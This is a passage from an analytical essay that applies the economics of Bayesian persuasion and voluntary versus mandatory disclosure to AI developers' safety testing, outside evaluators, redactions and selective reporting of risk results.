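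The deployer's decision depends only on expected severity, so the string method can be applied to a graph with expected severity on the horizontal axis. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this graph correctly shows whether the developer can gain from a test, but gives only an upper limit on how much. For a developer that simply opposes mitigation, the string gives an upper limit of 62.5% on how often it could avoid mitigation. Reaching that limit would require every mitigated model to have a severity of exactly 100, and the true maximum is 40%. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) works out which sets of averages a test can produce.

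### The curvature rule

If deployers can mitigate a little or a lot, the developer's best policy depends on how the amount of mitigation rises with belief. A developer that dislikes mitigation reveals everything if the amount is a concave function of belief, meaning that it rises fast at first and then levels off. It reveals nothing if the function is convex, rising slowly at first and then faster. This follows from Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that full disclosure is best when the sender's payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, and no disclosure is best when it is concave. (This developer's payoff is the amount of mitigation with a minus sign, which reverses the curve.)

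Suppose a deployer's first protective steps are cheap and the later ones very expensive, so that it removes a share of the risk equal to the square root of its belief. At a prior of 0.1, it removes 32% of the risk. With a perfect test, it removes all of the risk one time in ten and none otherwise, an average of 10%. The developer can therefore cut average mitigation by about two thirds by revealing everything, because the deployer was mitigating heavily on mild suspicion. If the first steps are the expensive ones and the deployer removes a share equal to the square of its belief, it removes only 1% of the risk at the prior. A perfect test would raise the average to 10%, so the developer discloses nothing. In the graded example in the last section, the deployer's mitigation was exactly proportional to its belief, so a developer that cares only about the average amount of mitigation is indifferent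 between all tests.

The same rule applies when many deployers each choose whether to mitigate. If they all see the same public report, the share that mitigates at a given belief is the share whose thresholds are below that belief. A developer that wants less mitigation should reveal everything if many deployers have low thresholds and progressively fewer have higher ones. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, no test changes the average number of deployers that mitigate.

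Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the rule to a lobbying group that can fund a study for a well-meaning politician. The group's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and an extreme policy it favours. The group funds a fully revealing study if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if that policy has less. This holds however extreme the favoured policy is. By the same reasoning, disclosure depends less on a developer's permanent dislike of mitigation than on whether the developer wants noticeably more mitigation when the hazard is worse.

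### Secret extra tests

All of these results assume commitment, which the developer needs more than the deployer does. If the developer with the monitoring service could change its report after seeing the result, it would always issue a warning, and nobody would mitigate.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that assuming the developer commits to a test and a reporting rule is a weaker assumption than it seems. The developer may even hide results, as long as deployers know which test it ran and can verify whatever it publishes, because they will treat silence as bad news (the "unraveling" argument). Kamenica and Gentzkow point to clinical trials, which major medical journals will consider only if the researchers registered them before enrolling any patients. They also prove that a developer can never do better without commitment than with it, so their results still give an upper bound on how far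 it can manipulate rational deployers.

A registered test does not stop a developer from running others in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits to one public test and may then run more in secret and publish only the results it likes. The paper was motivated by drug companies, which can run further trials after approval. Merck delayed releasing data from such trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Even legal duties to report may not work well. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials that had to submit results in 2018 and 2019, of which only 40.9% did so within the required year.

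Their main finding is that secret tests prevent the sender from reaching its full-commitment payoff when two conditions both hold. First, the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender could have run. Second, the sender's best public test sometimes produces a "non-credible" belief, one at which the sender would gain by proving some fact that the belief leaves open.

The developers in the two-action examples pass this test. A developer that wants mitigation already gets it after a warning, and after a clean result there is no hazard left to prove. The same holds for a developer that opposes mitigation, with the results reversed. The plan can fail when there are three levels of action. An example from Dai and colleagues can be restated for a deployer that switches a model off if the chance that it is benign is below one third, restricts it if the chance is between one third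 and two thirds, and uses it freely if the chance is above two thirds. The developer's payoff is 0 if the model is switched off, 2 if its use is restricted and 3 if it is used freely.

Suppose one model in four is benign. The developer's best public test passes all the benign models and two thirds of the hazardous ones. A model that passes has a one-third chance of being benign, just high enough for deployers to use it with restrictions. But a developer with access to a second, perfect test would run it secretly and publish the result only if the model was benign, so that deployers would use it without restrictions. If deployers think that half of developers can do this, a pass with no second result means only a 20% chance that the model is benign, and they switch it off. Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium in this case gives the developer what it could earn under full commitment.

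If deployers know how many extra tests the developer could have run, the developer can repair the damage by publishing that many results, even from tests that show nothing, to prove that it has hidden none. If deployers think any number of tests is possible, then in one equilibrium the developer reveals the whole truth in its public test, because deployers assume the worst about anything it leaves unclear. This suspicion hurts the developer but helps deployers, who gained nothing from the full-commitment test in the two-action examples.

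Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, first posted in 2025, also remove the public test. The sender tests in private and publishes whichever results it likes, but cannot forge any. They show that the sender can still achieve its full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a "punishing action". This is an action that is reasonable under some belief and that the sender likes no better than any action in its original plan.

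The sender can often manage this by repeating one test as many times as it can and publishing the result it prefers. Suppose the developer that wants mitigation is equally likely to be able to run its test once or twice, with independent errors. The test flags every hazardous model and a third of the benign ones. If the deployer took a warning at face value, its belief that the model is hazardous would rise to 0.25. But the deployer knows the developer may have run the test twice, so its belief rises only to 0.2. Again, 44% of benign models end up with a published warning. The developer needs a more precise test than before to produce the same belief, but the deployer is no better off.

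Arieli and Stewart's condition that the sender can always test is essential in both two-action examples. If a developer sometimes cannot test, it will sometimes have nothing to publish. Deployers must then respond to silence in the way the developer likes least, because otherwise it would hide its bad results. For the developer that wants mitigation, some hazardous models then go unmitigated, which never happens under its best plan. Arieli and Stewart prove that any chance of having no test, however small, prevents the developer from achieving the full-commitment payoff.

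The two papers seem to disagree about deployers with more than two actions mostly because they define equilibrium differently. Dai and colleagues require the deployer to accept conclusive proof even when it did not expect any, while Arieli and Stewart's main result does not. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, their condition for a sender whose preferences don't depend on the truth matches Dai and colleagues' credibility condition. Dai and colleagues' definition seems to fit AI safety better, since a deployer is unlikely to disregard verified proof that a model is benign.

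### Thresholds announced in advance

Several AI developers limit their own discretion by publishing thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promising particular safeguards if a model crosses them. In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported that neither new model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that it therefore kept the same safeguards. It also said that it measures capabilities at the models' maximum reasoning effort, which gives it less room to choose a flattering setting afterward.

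A threshold fixed in advance is close to what the theory calls commitment, but the developer still decides where to put it. The report of "no action needed" up to a severity of 40 was honest and followed a rule fixed in advance, but it was worth nothing to deployers. Developers can also move their thresholds. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes how Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024 with a version that it called more flexible, with new capability thresholds. Such revisions may be justified, because tests go out of date quickly, but the freedom to make them weakens the commitment.

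Deployers also need to know what the test measures. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the results of benchmarks, which are automatically graded sets of questions, because they had too little information about the other evaluations. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A developer that commits to a test outsiders can't interpret has not committed to much, because deployers can't tell what to conclude from a pass.

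### Outside evaluators

A developer can also have an outside group run the test. In October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received hardware and office space from Anthropic, along with roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the things Anthropic can redact.

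Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. These reviews may well improve Anthropic's safety work, but a developer that can block a report after reading it has made no commitment that deployers can rely on.

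OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

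Critics have focused on who controls the scope of the assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff members Apollo can speak with and can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

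An outside evaluator's scope matters more than these complaints suggest. An evaluator that faithfully runs the developer's chosen test and publishes the result gives the developer the commitment it needs to carry out the over-warning or under-warning plans above. Deployers gain only if the evaluator can also choose a more precise test than the developer would. METR's access at Anthropic gives it a better chance of doing this than a fixed list of questions would.

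Evaluators also need enough access and time to find hazards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that longer and deeper access would reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. They also recommend letting evaluators keep access to the same version of a model, so that others can repeat the tests and developers can't pick out the best runs.

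Deployers cannot easily see how hard an evaluator worked. Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, study an intermediary that chooses its test in private and bears the cost, and give AI auditors as an example. In their model, an auditor paid a flat fee will choose the test its client prefers if it values the outcomes in the same way as the client. This does not help deployers when the client is a developer that wants to hide hazards. Under the same flat fee, an auditor that cares only about its fee and its costs would do no testing.

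### What redaction rights leave open

Suppose an evaluator runs the 90%/10% test on 1,000 models at the prior of 0.1, and the developer redacts half of the 180 warnings. If readers can't tell that anything is missing, the chance of a hazard after an apparently clean report rises from 1.2% to 6%, and 45 more hazardous models go unmitigated.

If the evaluator marks every redaction and developers redact for no other reason, the trick fails. Half of the redacted reports then concern hazardous models, so deployers mitigate whenever they see a redaction. But developers also redact legitimate secrets. If they do so in a fifth of the clean reports, only 47 of the 254 redacted reports, or 18.5%, concern hazardous models. That is just under the 20% threshold, so deployers do nothing and the trick works.

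Deployers can tell the two kinds apart if the evaluator may state whether the missing material affected its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted, apart from cases noted in the text. METR also read the unredacted version of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risks and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked.

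OpenAI's rules on what outside evaluators can disclose have changed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public received only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's terms, which Zvi quotes, are better for readers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI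 refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

A developer can also leave evidence out of a report from the start, so that there is nothing to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions in a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic. But the report relied on evidence that was not public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

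Timing is another gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay does not harm deployers if the model is not yet on sale. If they are already using it, the delay leaves them unprotected against a hazard known to the developer but not to them.

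## Disclosing or withholding a result already known

A developer that has made no promise about disclosure can see its test result before deciding whether to publish it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that publishing good results and withholding bad ones can fail completely, because customers who know that a result exists will guess that an unpublished one is bad.

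Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may print a vague label or none, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

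### How silence unravels

Suppose a test measures the severity of a model's faults, which is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. A developer loses more sales when deployers expect its model's faults to be more severe. If no developer published its result, deployers would expect a severity of 50, so developers with results of 0 or 25 would gain by publishing. Once they do, the average severity among the remaining developers is 75, so a developer with a result of 50 publishes too. The average then rises to 87.5, and a developer with a result of 75 also publishes. Only developers with a result of 100 are left, so deployers can infer the result of any developer that doesn't publish.

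In the running example, if every developer runs a perfect test and publishes only clean results, a deployer that sees no result raises its belief that the model is hazardous from 0.1 to 1. Deployers then mitigate only the hazardous models, at an average cost of 2, the lowest they could achieve if the law forced every developer to publish.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who earns a commission and has several pieces of data about a product, any of which he can hide but not misreport. His report must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full data would, or he would show the full data instead. A rational buyer's expectations are right on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either. The report must therefore reveal everything that matters to the buyer.

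### What the argument assumes

Deployers must be able to check what the developer publishes, and publishing must be free. Deployers must also know that the developer has a result, be suspicious if it publishes nothing, and know which action the developer wants them to take. Each of these conditions can fail in real markets.

A claim must be checkable to be credible. In Grossman's example, a doctor can credibly say which medical school they attended, but not that they are the best ulcer doctor in the world. If deployers can't check the claim that a model is safe, developers of hazardous models will make it too, and the deployer's belief stays at 0.1.

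Deployers that don't know what a developer wants can't tell what kind of result it is hiding. A developer that sells monitoring services wants deployers to mitigate, so it hides clean results, while a developer that fears losing sales hides warnings. Suppose every developer has run a perfect test and deployers can't tell the two kinds of developer apart. If more than about 31% of developers want mitigation, the probability of a hazard that a deployer infers from seeing no result stays below 0.2, the threshold for mitigating. Hazardous models whose developers hid the warning then go unprotected.

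### Did the developer test at all?

Milgrom points out that buyers in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Deployers rarely can, so they may not know whether a silent developer has a bad result or never ran the test.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the same difficulty in company accounts. He asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing future earnings. One reason is that shareholders can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

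Suppose a share t of developers run a perfect test and the rest run none. Deployers know t, but not which developers tested. Developers publish clean results and hide bad ones. Silence then comes from all the hazardous models, which are 0.1 of the total, and from the benign models that nobody tested, which are 0.9(1 − t). The deployer's belief after silence is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − t)) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9t).

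This reaches the threshold of 0.2 only when t is at least 5/9, or about 56%.

| Share of developers that test | Belief after silence | Deployer's response to silence | Expected cost if developers hide bad results | Expected cost if they publish everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | Does nothing | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.18 | Does nothing | 10 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.36 | Mitigates | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 1 | Mitigates | 2 | 2 |

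When half of developers test, they find 50 hazardous models in every 1,000 but hide the results, and no deployer protects itself against any of these models. Deployers are no better off than if nobody had tested. When 80% of developers test, hiding a hazardous result no longer works, because deployers suspect any model without a disclosed result. They pay to mitigate 280 models in every 1,000, including 180 benign models that nobody tested.

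A less precise test makes it easier for developers to withhold a bad result without triggering mitigation. With the 90%/10% test, silence triggers mitigation only if at least 65% of developers test. If the test flagged 40% of benign models rather than 10%, every developer would have to test for silence to raise the deployer's belief to 0.2.

Deployers may know that a developer ran a test but not whether it got a clear result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality, so buyers can't distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one. The t in the formula above is therefore better read as the share of developers that have a clear result.

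When hazards vary in severity, developers hide only the worst results. Suppose severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer loses a little revenue for each extra point that deployers expect. There is then a cutoff below which developers publish. At the cutoff, the true severity is exactly what deployers would expect from silence, so the developer gains nothing either way. Solving for this point gives a cutoff of

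100 × (1 − √(1 − t)) / t.

Developers withhold results above 59 if half of them test, and above 69 if 80% do. Even when 99% test, those with results above 91 stay silent, because users can't distinguish them from the few that never tested.

Bad news from outside can lead developers to publish some of these results. Jung and Kwon suggest that investors can catch managers who withheld information this way, because managers may release it after investors independently learn something bad, to show that matters are less bad than feared. Suppose 80% of developers test, and an accident then shows that a certain model's severity is at least 60. The cutoff for that model rises from 69 to 88. A developer with a result of 75 would have withheld it before the accident but now publishes it, and deployers can see that it had the result all along.

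### When publishing is costly

Publishing a result takes staff time, may help competitors and can create legal risk. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises two findings by Verrecchia on fixed disclosure costs. A higher cost raises the standard a result must meet before a company will publish it, and more precise information lowers that standard, because withholding it does the company more harm.

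Suppose every developer tests its model, and publishing the result reduces revenue by as much as 20 extra points of expected severity would. Developers then publish results up to 60. A developer with a result of 60 earns the same whether or not it publishes. If it publishes, it earns as much as it would if deployers expected a severity of 80, and 80 is also the average severity of the unpublished models. Deployers' estimates for the unpublished models are right on average, but they can't distinguish a model with a severity of 61 from one with a severity of 100.

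Developers withhold results more often when the test is noisier. Suppose a noisier test can move the expected severity only to values between 25 and 75, all equally likely. Developers then publish only if the expected severity is below 35, which happens 20% of the time instead of 60%. A precise evaluation is also more useful to deployers when it is published.

Even a tiny cost can stop disclosure altogether if publishing a clean result brings no benefit. In the running example, deployers don't mitigate at the prior of 0.1. If every developer stays silent, one with a clean result has no reason to pay to publish it, since its customers aren't mitigating anyway. Deployers' belief stays at 0.1, and they leave all hazardous models unprotected even though every developer knows whether its own model is hazardous. But full disclosure can also sustain itself. If deployers expect clean results and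 treat silence as a warning, developers with benign models will publish as long as that costs less than the sales they would otherwise lose. Which outcome occurs depends on what deployers expect.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to absorb only some of the salesman's data. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. Suppose a developer runs the 90%/10% test ten times, with independent errors, and deployers have time to read one result. A developer that picks the best result can show a clean one for 65% of hazardous models. A deployer that accounts for this selection lowers its probability that the model is hazardous from 0.1 to only about 0.07, while one that ignores it lowers the probability to 0.012.

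### Readers who trust silence too much

The calculations so far assume that deployers think carefully about why a developer is silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. Senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers, who then had to act with or without it. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, unless they got repeated feedback.

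The senders' expectations were accurate, which suggests that they kept quiet when silence benefited them. In the running example, a deployer doesn't have to be very naive to be exploited. If 80% of developers test but a deployer thinks only half do, its belief after silence is 0.18 instead of 0.36. It therefore does nothing, and its expected cost is 10 instead of 5.6. Feedback may not correct the mistake quickly. A deployer whose chatbot has caused no trouble for a year still doesn't know whether the developer was hiding a bad result.

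Critics who publish unfavourable evidence can help naive readers, but giving both sides equal space can still leave a wrong impression. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, model two advocates who choose which true findings to show a reader, who averages what is shown. In their example, one finding in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If one advocate fills half of the space with 9s and the other fills half with 4s, the reader arrives at 6.5. Cao and Sun instead assign each finding its own space in advance and leave that space empty if the advocate withholds the finding. With many findings, the advocate for high values can fill only a fifth of its spaces, while its opponent can fill four fifths of its own, and the reader arrives at the true average. A website that compares AI models could likewise list each planned test beforehand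 and not let developers fill a gap with a better result from elsewhere.

Some users don't know there is anything to be suspicious about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient. Aware consumers know about the ingredient but not how much harm it does. Unaware consumers have never thought about it and will pay as if the product were harmless. The firm can advertise the true level of harm for free, but the advertisement also alerts some unaware consumers to the ingredient.

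If the firm stays silent, aware consumers assume the average harm among silent firms. If it advertises, they learn the true level of harm, but so do some consumers who would otherwise have assumed there was none. The firm advertises only if the harm is low enough that the gain among aware consumers outweighs the loss among the newly alerted. Suppose 40% of consumers are aware, harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the firm sells to both groups whether or not it advertises.

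| Who sees the disclosure | The firm discloses harm up to |
|---|---|
| Aware consumers and everyone else | 25 |
| Aware consumers and a third of the others | 50 |
| Aware consumers and a twelfth of the others | 80 |
| Aware consumers only | 100 |

Better targeting therefore leads the firm to disclose more, because it can keep the information from more of the unaware consumers. By the same logic, an AI developer may be candid in a long technical report that mostly specialists read, but much less candid if it must show the same finding to every user in the chat window. The report helps specialists but doesn't inform the people who are least aware of the risk.

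Li and colleagues also find that firms disclose more when more consumers are already aware. They cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, when milk powder producers began advertising that their products contained no melamine after news coverage had made the public aware of the contaminant.

### What AI developers publish

If unraveling worked well in the AI industry, developers would publish nearly everything and differ little from one another. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving IBM 95 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the index had changed its questions and added companies, but scores also fell at companies that appeared in both years. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

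These scores cover much more than safety, including training data, computing power and effects on the economy. Only four companies had published pre-release risk results on time. The index found that companies tend to publish some risk evaluations but say little about their methods, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Without knowing the overlap, a deployer can't tell whether a model did well on a test because the answers were in its training data.

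Selective reporting is easier to see when tests can be run both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could do after getting around them, and tests with safeguards show how well the safeguards resist attack. Bowen and colleagues checked which of these results companies had reported for a set of models, most of them released in 2024.

| Developer and model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
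|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with few details |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | No | Basic results only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (weapons tests) | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Practice has changed since then, at least in places. For example, Anthropic's figures for attacks on the browser agent in Claude Opus 4.8 cover both conditions.

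Readers may suspect that each company left out the half that looked worse. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) provide a rough way to check. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge of chemistry with harmless-looking questions. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the model complied.

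| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The results that Anthropic and Google left out would probably have looked fairly good. Anthropic had omitted results with safeguards on, but Claude complied with few of the dangerous requests. Gemini had the least chemistry knowledge of the four models, yet Google had omitted its results with safeguards off. This is weak evidence against the idea that companies publish good results and hide bad ones, since it covers one subject and uses a stand-in for the real tests.

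### Which assumption fails?

Dye's model fits DeepSeek best, because DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of V3 and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had run one and had a result to hide. Dye's model explains Meta's behaviour less well, because deployers knew that Meta had tested. Meta's one sentence on Llama 3.1, that it had found no "meaningful uplift" in the abilities of malicious actors, resembles the vague label on Grossman's box of apples. A sceptical deployer would assume that Meta had run the weakest test that could support the sentence. Meta may have expected its readers to be less sceptical, or it may have seen little commercial benefit in telling them more.

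The most plausible explanation for the biggest developers' silence is that disclosing more has drawbacks and brings them little benefit. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that appear in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. The index's researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. The index's history also suggests that companies often withhold information that wouldn't make them look bad. When the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports in 2024, the companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Several revealed, for instance, that they had not used human labour to create training data, which they could presumably have disclosed a year earlier but had little reason to.

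Customers' awareness probably matters too. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which are more likely than casual users to know what to ask. This fits the model by Li and colleagues, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that business customers demand paperwork before signing a contract.

The available data can't settle the matter, because the index records only whether a company published something, not what the missing information would have shown. A developer that withheld a terrible result gets the same zero as one that never ran the test or didn't bother to write it up. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need results that came out without the developer's help or against its wishes, through court cases, leaks or independent testing. If the hidden results were much worse than the published ones, developers would be choosing what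 to hide, but if they were about the same, cost or indifference would be the better explanation.

Test dates could also help distinguish developers that withheld a result from those that never tested. After an accident, a developer that had withheld a moderately bad result can publish it within days, with a test date before the accident, while one that had never tested will need time to produce a result.

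## Whether the developer tests at all: disclosure duties and liability

A developer that never runs a test has no bad results to publish. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to argue that AI firms may have reasons not to produce evidence about risks, as well as reasons to hide it. A law that forces developers to publish whatever they find can further discourage testing, because a developer that must publish bad results has more to lose by looking for them.

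### What deployers do without a test

Suppose a developer loses revenue r whenever deployers mitigate. A perfect test is free, but if the developer runs it, the law requires it to publish the result. At the prior of 0.1, deployers mitigate only if a test finds a hazard, so a developer that doesn't test loses nothing. A developer that tests finds a hazard one time in ten and loses 0.1r on average. So it doesn't test, even though the test would have saved each deployer 8.

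At a prior of 0.4, deployers mitigate unless they hear good news. A developer therefore loses r for certain if it doesn't test, but only 40% of the time if it does. Testing saves the developer 0.6r on average, so it will pay up to that much for a test.

The developer's incentive to test depends mostly on what deployers do when they have no test results, so it changes abruptly at the mitigation threshold, a prior of 0.2. Just below the threshold, deployers use untested models freely, so a test can only lose the developer sales, and testing costs it almost 0.2r. Just above it, deployers protect themselves against untested models, so a test can only win sales back, and testing earns the developer almost 0.8r. Developers with a good safety record may therefore have the least reason to test.

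Deployers could try to induce testing by treating every untested model as hazardous. At the prior of 0.1, testing would then earn the developer 0.9r, and deployers' expected cost would fall from 10 to 2. But an individual deployer can't easily carry out the threat, because once the developer has decided not to test, mitigation costs the deployer 20 and saves it only 10 on average. The deployer needs something that binds it to mitigate, such as a company policy, a condition in its insurance contract or a regulation. If the developer still doesn't test, the deployer must then pay the 20.

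### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) credits Kronman with suggesting informally in 1978 that people acquire more information when they don't have to disclose it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied testing and disclosure when testing is free. Farrell (1986) and Shavell (1994) observed that firms have a stronger incentive to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell added that the extra information can make society better off, even though firms hide some of it.

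The running example shows how this can happen with a free test. Suppose there is no duty to disclose and deployers expect every developer to test. They then treat silence as proof of a hazard. A developer that doesn't test loses r for certain, so all developers test, and deployers' expected cost is 2. Suppose the government then introduces a duty to disclose and enforces it perfectly. Deployers know that a silent developer can't be hiding a test result, so after silence they put the probability of a hazard at 0.1 and do nothing. Developers no longer lose r by staying silent, so they stop testing, and deployers' expected cost rises to 10.

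Without a disclosure duty, this good outcome depends on deployers being suspicious enough of a developer's silence. If they expect few developers to test, they won't treat silence as a bad sign, and developers again gain nothing from testing.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm sells a different product and can pay to learn its expected harm, h. The cost of learning h varies between firms. A firm that knows h can prove it to consumers, but consumers can't tell whether a silent firm has tested. If disclosure is mandatory, they assume that a silent firm doesn't know h, and expect the average harm, E(h). If disclosure is voluntary, they expect

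E(h|N) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h ≥ E(h|N)),

where N stands for non-disclosure and q is the share of silent firms that never tested. The last term is the average harm among firms that tested and hid the result. A firm publishes only if its h is below E(h|N), since otherwise consumers think better of it when it says nothing. The cutoff works as in Dye's model, but here firms also decide whether to test.

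Suppose again that severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and that half of developers test. Each developer loses 1 for every point of severity that deployers expect. As the last section showed, developers who test publish results up to about 59, and deployers expect a severity of about 59 when a developer publishes nothing.

| | Average loss if it tests | Average loss if it doesn't | Value of testing |
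|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 41 | 59 | 17 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Half of the 17 comes from the chance to hide a bad result, and half from the suspicion a developer faces when it has nothing to publish. (The figures in the first row are rounded.) Polinsky and Shavell find the same two effects, but in their model testing has some value to a firm even under mandatory disclosure, because the firm can adjust its price to the result.

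### Why firms may test too little

A firm pays the whole cost of a test but usually gets only part of the benefit. Polinsky and Shavell show that if disclosure is mandatory and the demand curve is a straight line, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

To see why, let A be the most that any buyer would pay for the product, minus the cost of making it, and let b be the slope of the demand curve. If the expected harm is h, the largest possible gain to society from selling the product is (A − h)²/2b. A monopolist that sets its own price makes a profit of (A − h)²/4b, half as much. The firm's profit is half of society's gain for every value of h, so its benefit from learning h is also half. Provided the product is worth selling at every level of harm, the value of the information is

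Var(h)/2b for society and Var(h)/4b for the firm.

Suppose a test costs 7 and its information is worth 10 to society but only 5 to the firm. The firm won't run the test, even though society would benefit from it. Voluntary disclosure makes testing more profitable, so it can partly correct the problem of too little testing.

Information can also be worth more to the firm than to society. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples with two kinds of buyer, it is worth 0.22 to the firm and 0.18 to society, because the firm uses it to get more money from the buyers who value the product most.

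### When each rule is better

Mandatory disclosure gives buyers better information about the products firms have tested, but voluntary disclosure can lead them to test more products. Polinsky and Shavell use two examples to show that either effect can be larger. In both examples, 90% of buyers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7, and its harm is either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the others.

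| | Harm is usually low | Harm is usually high |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that harm is 4 | 80% | 25% |
| Value of testing to the firm, mandatory / voluntary | 0.22 / 0.53 | 0.175 / 0.218 |
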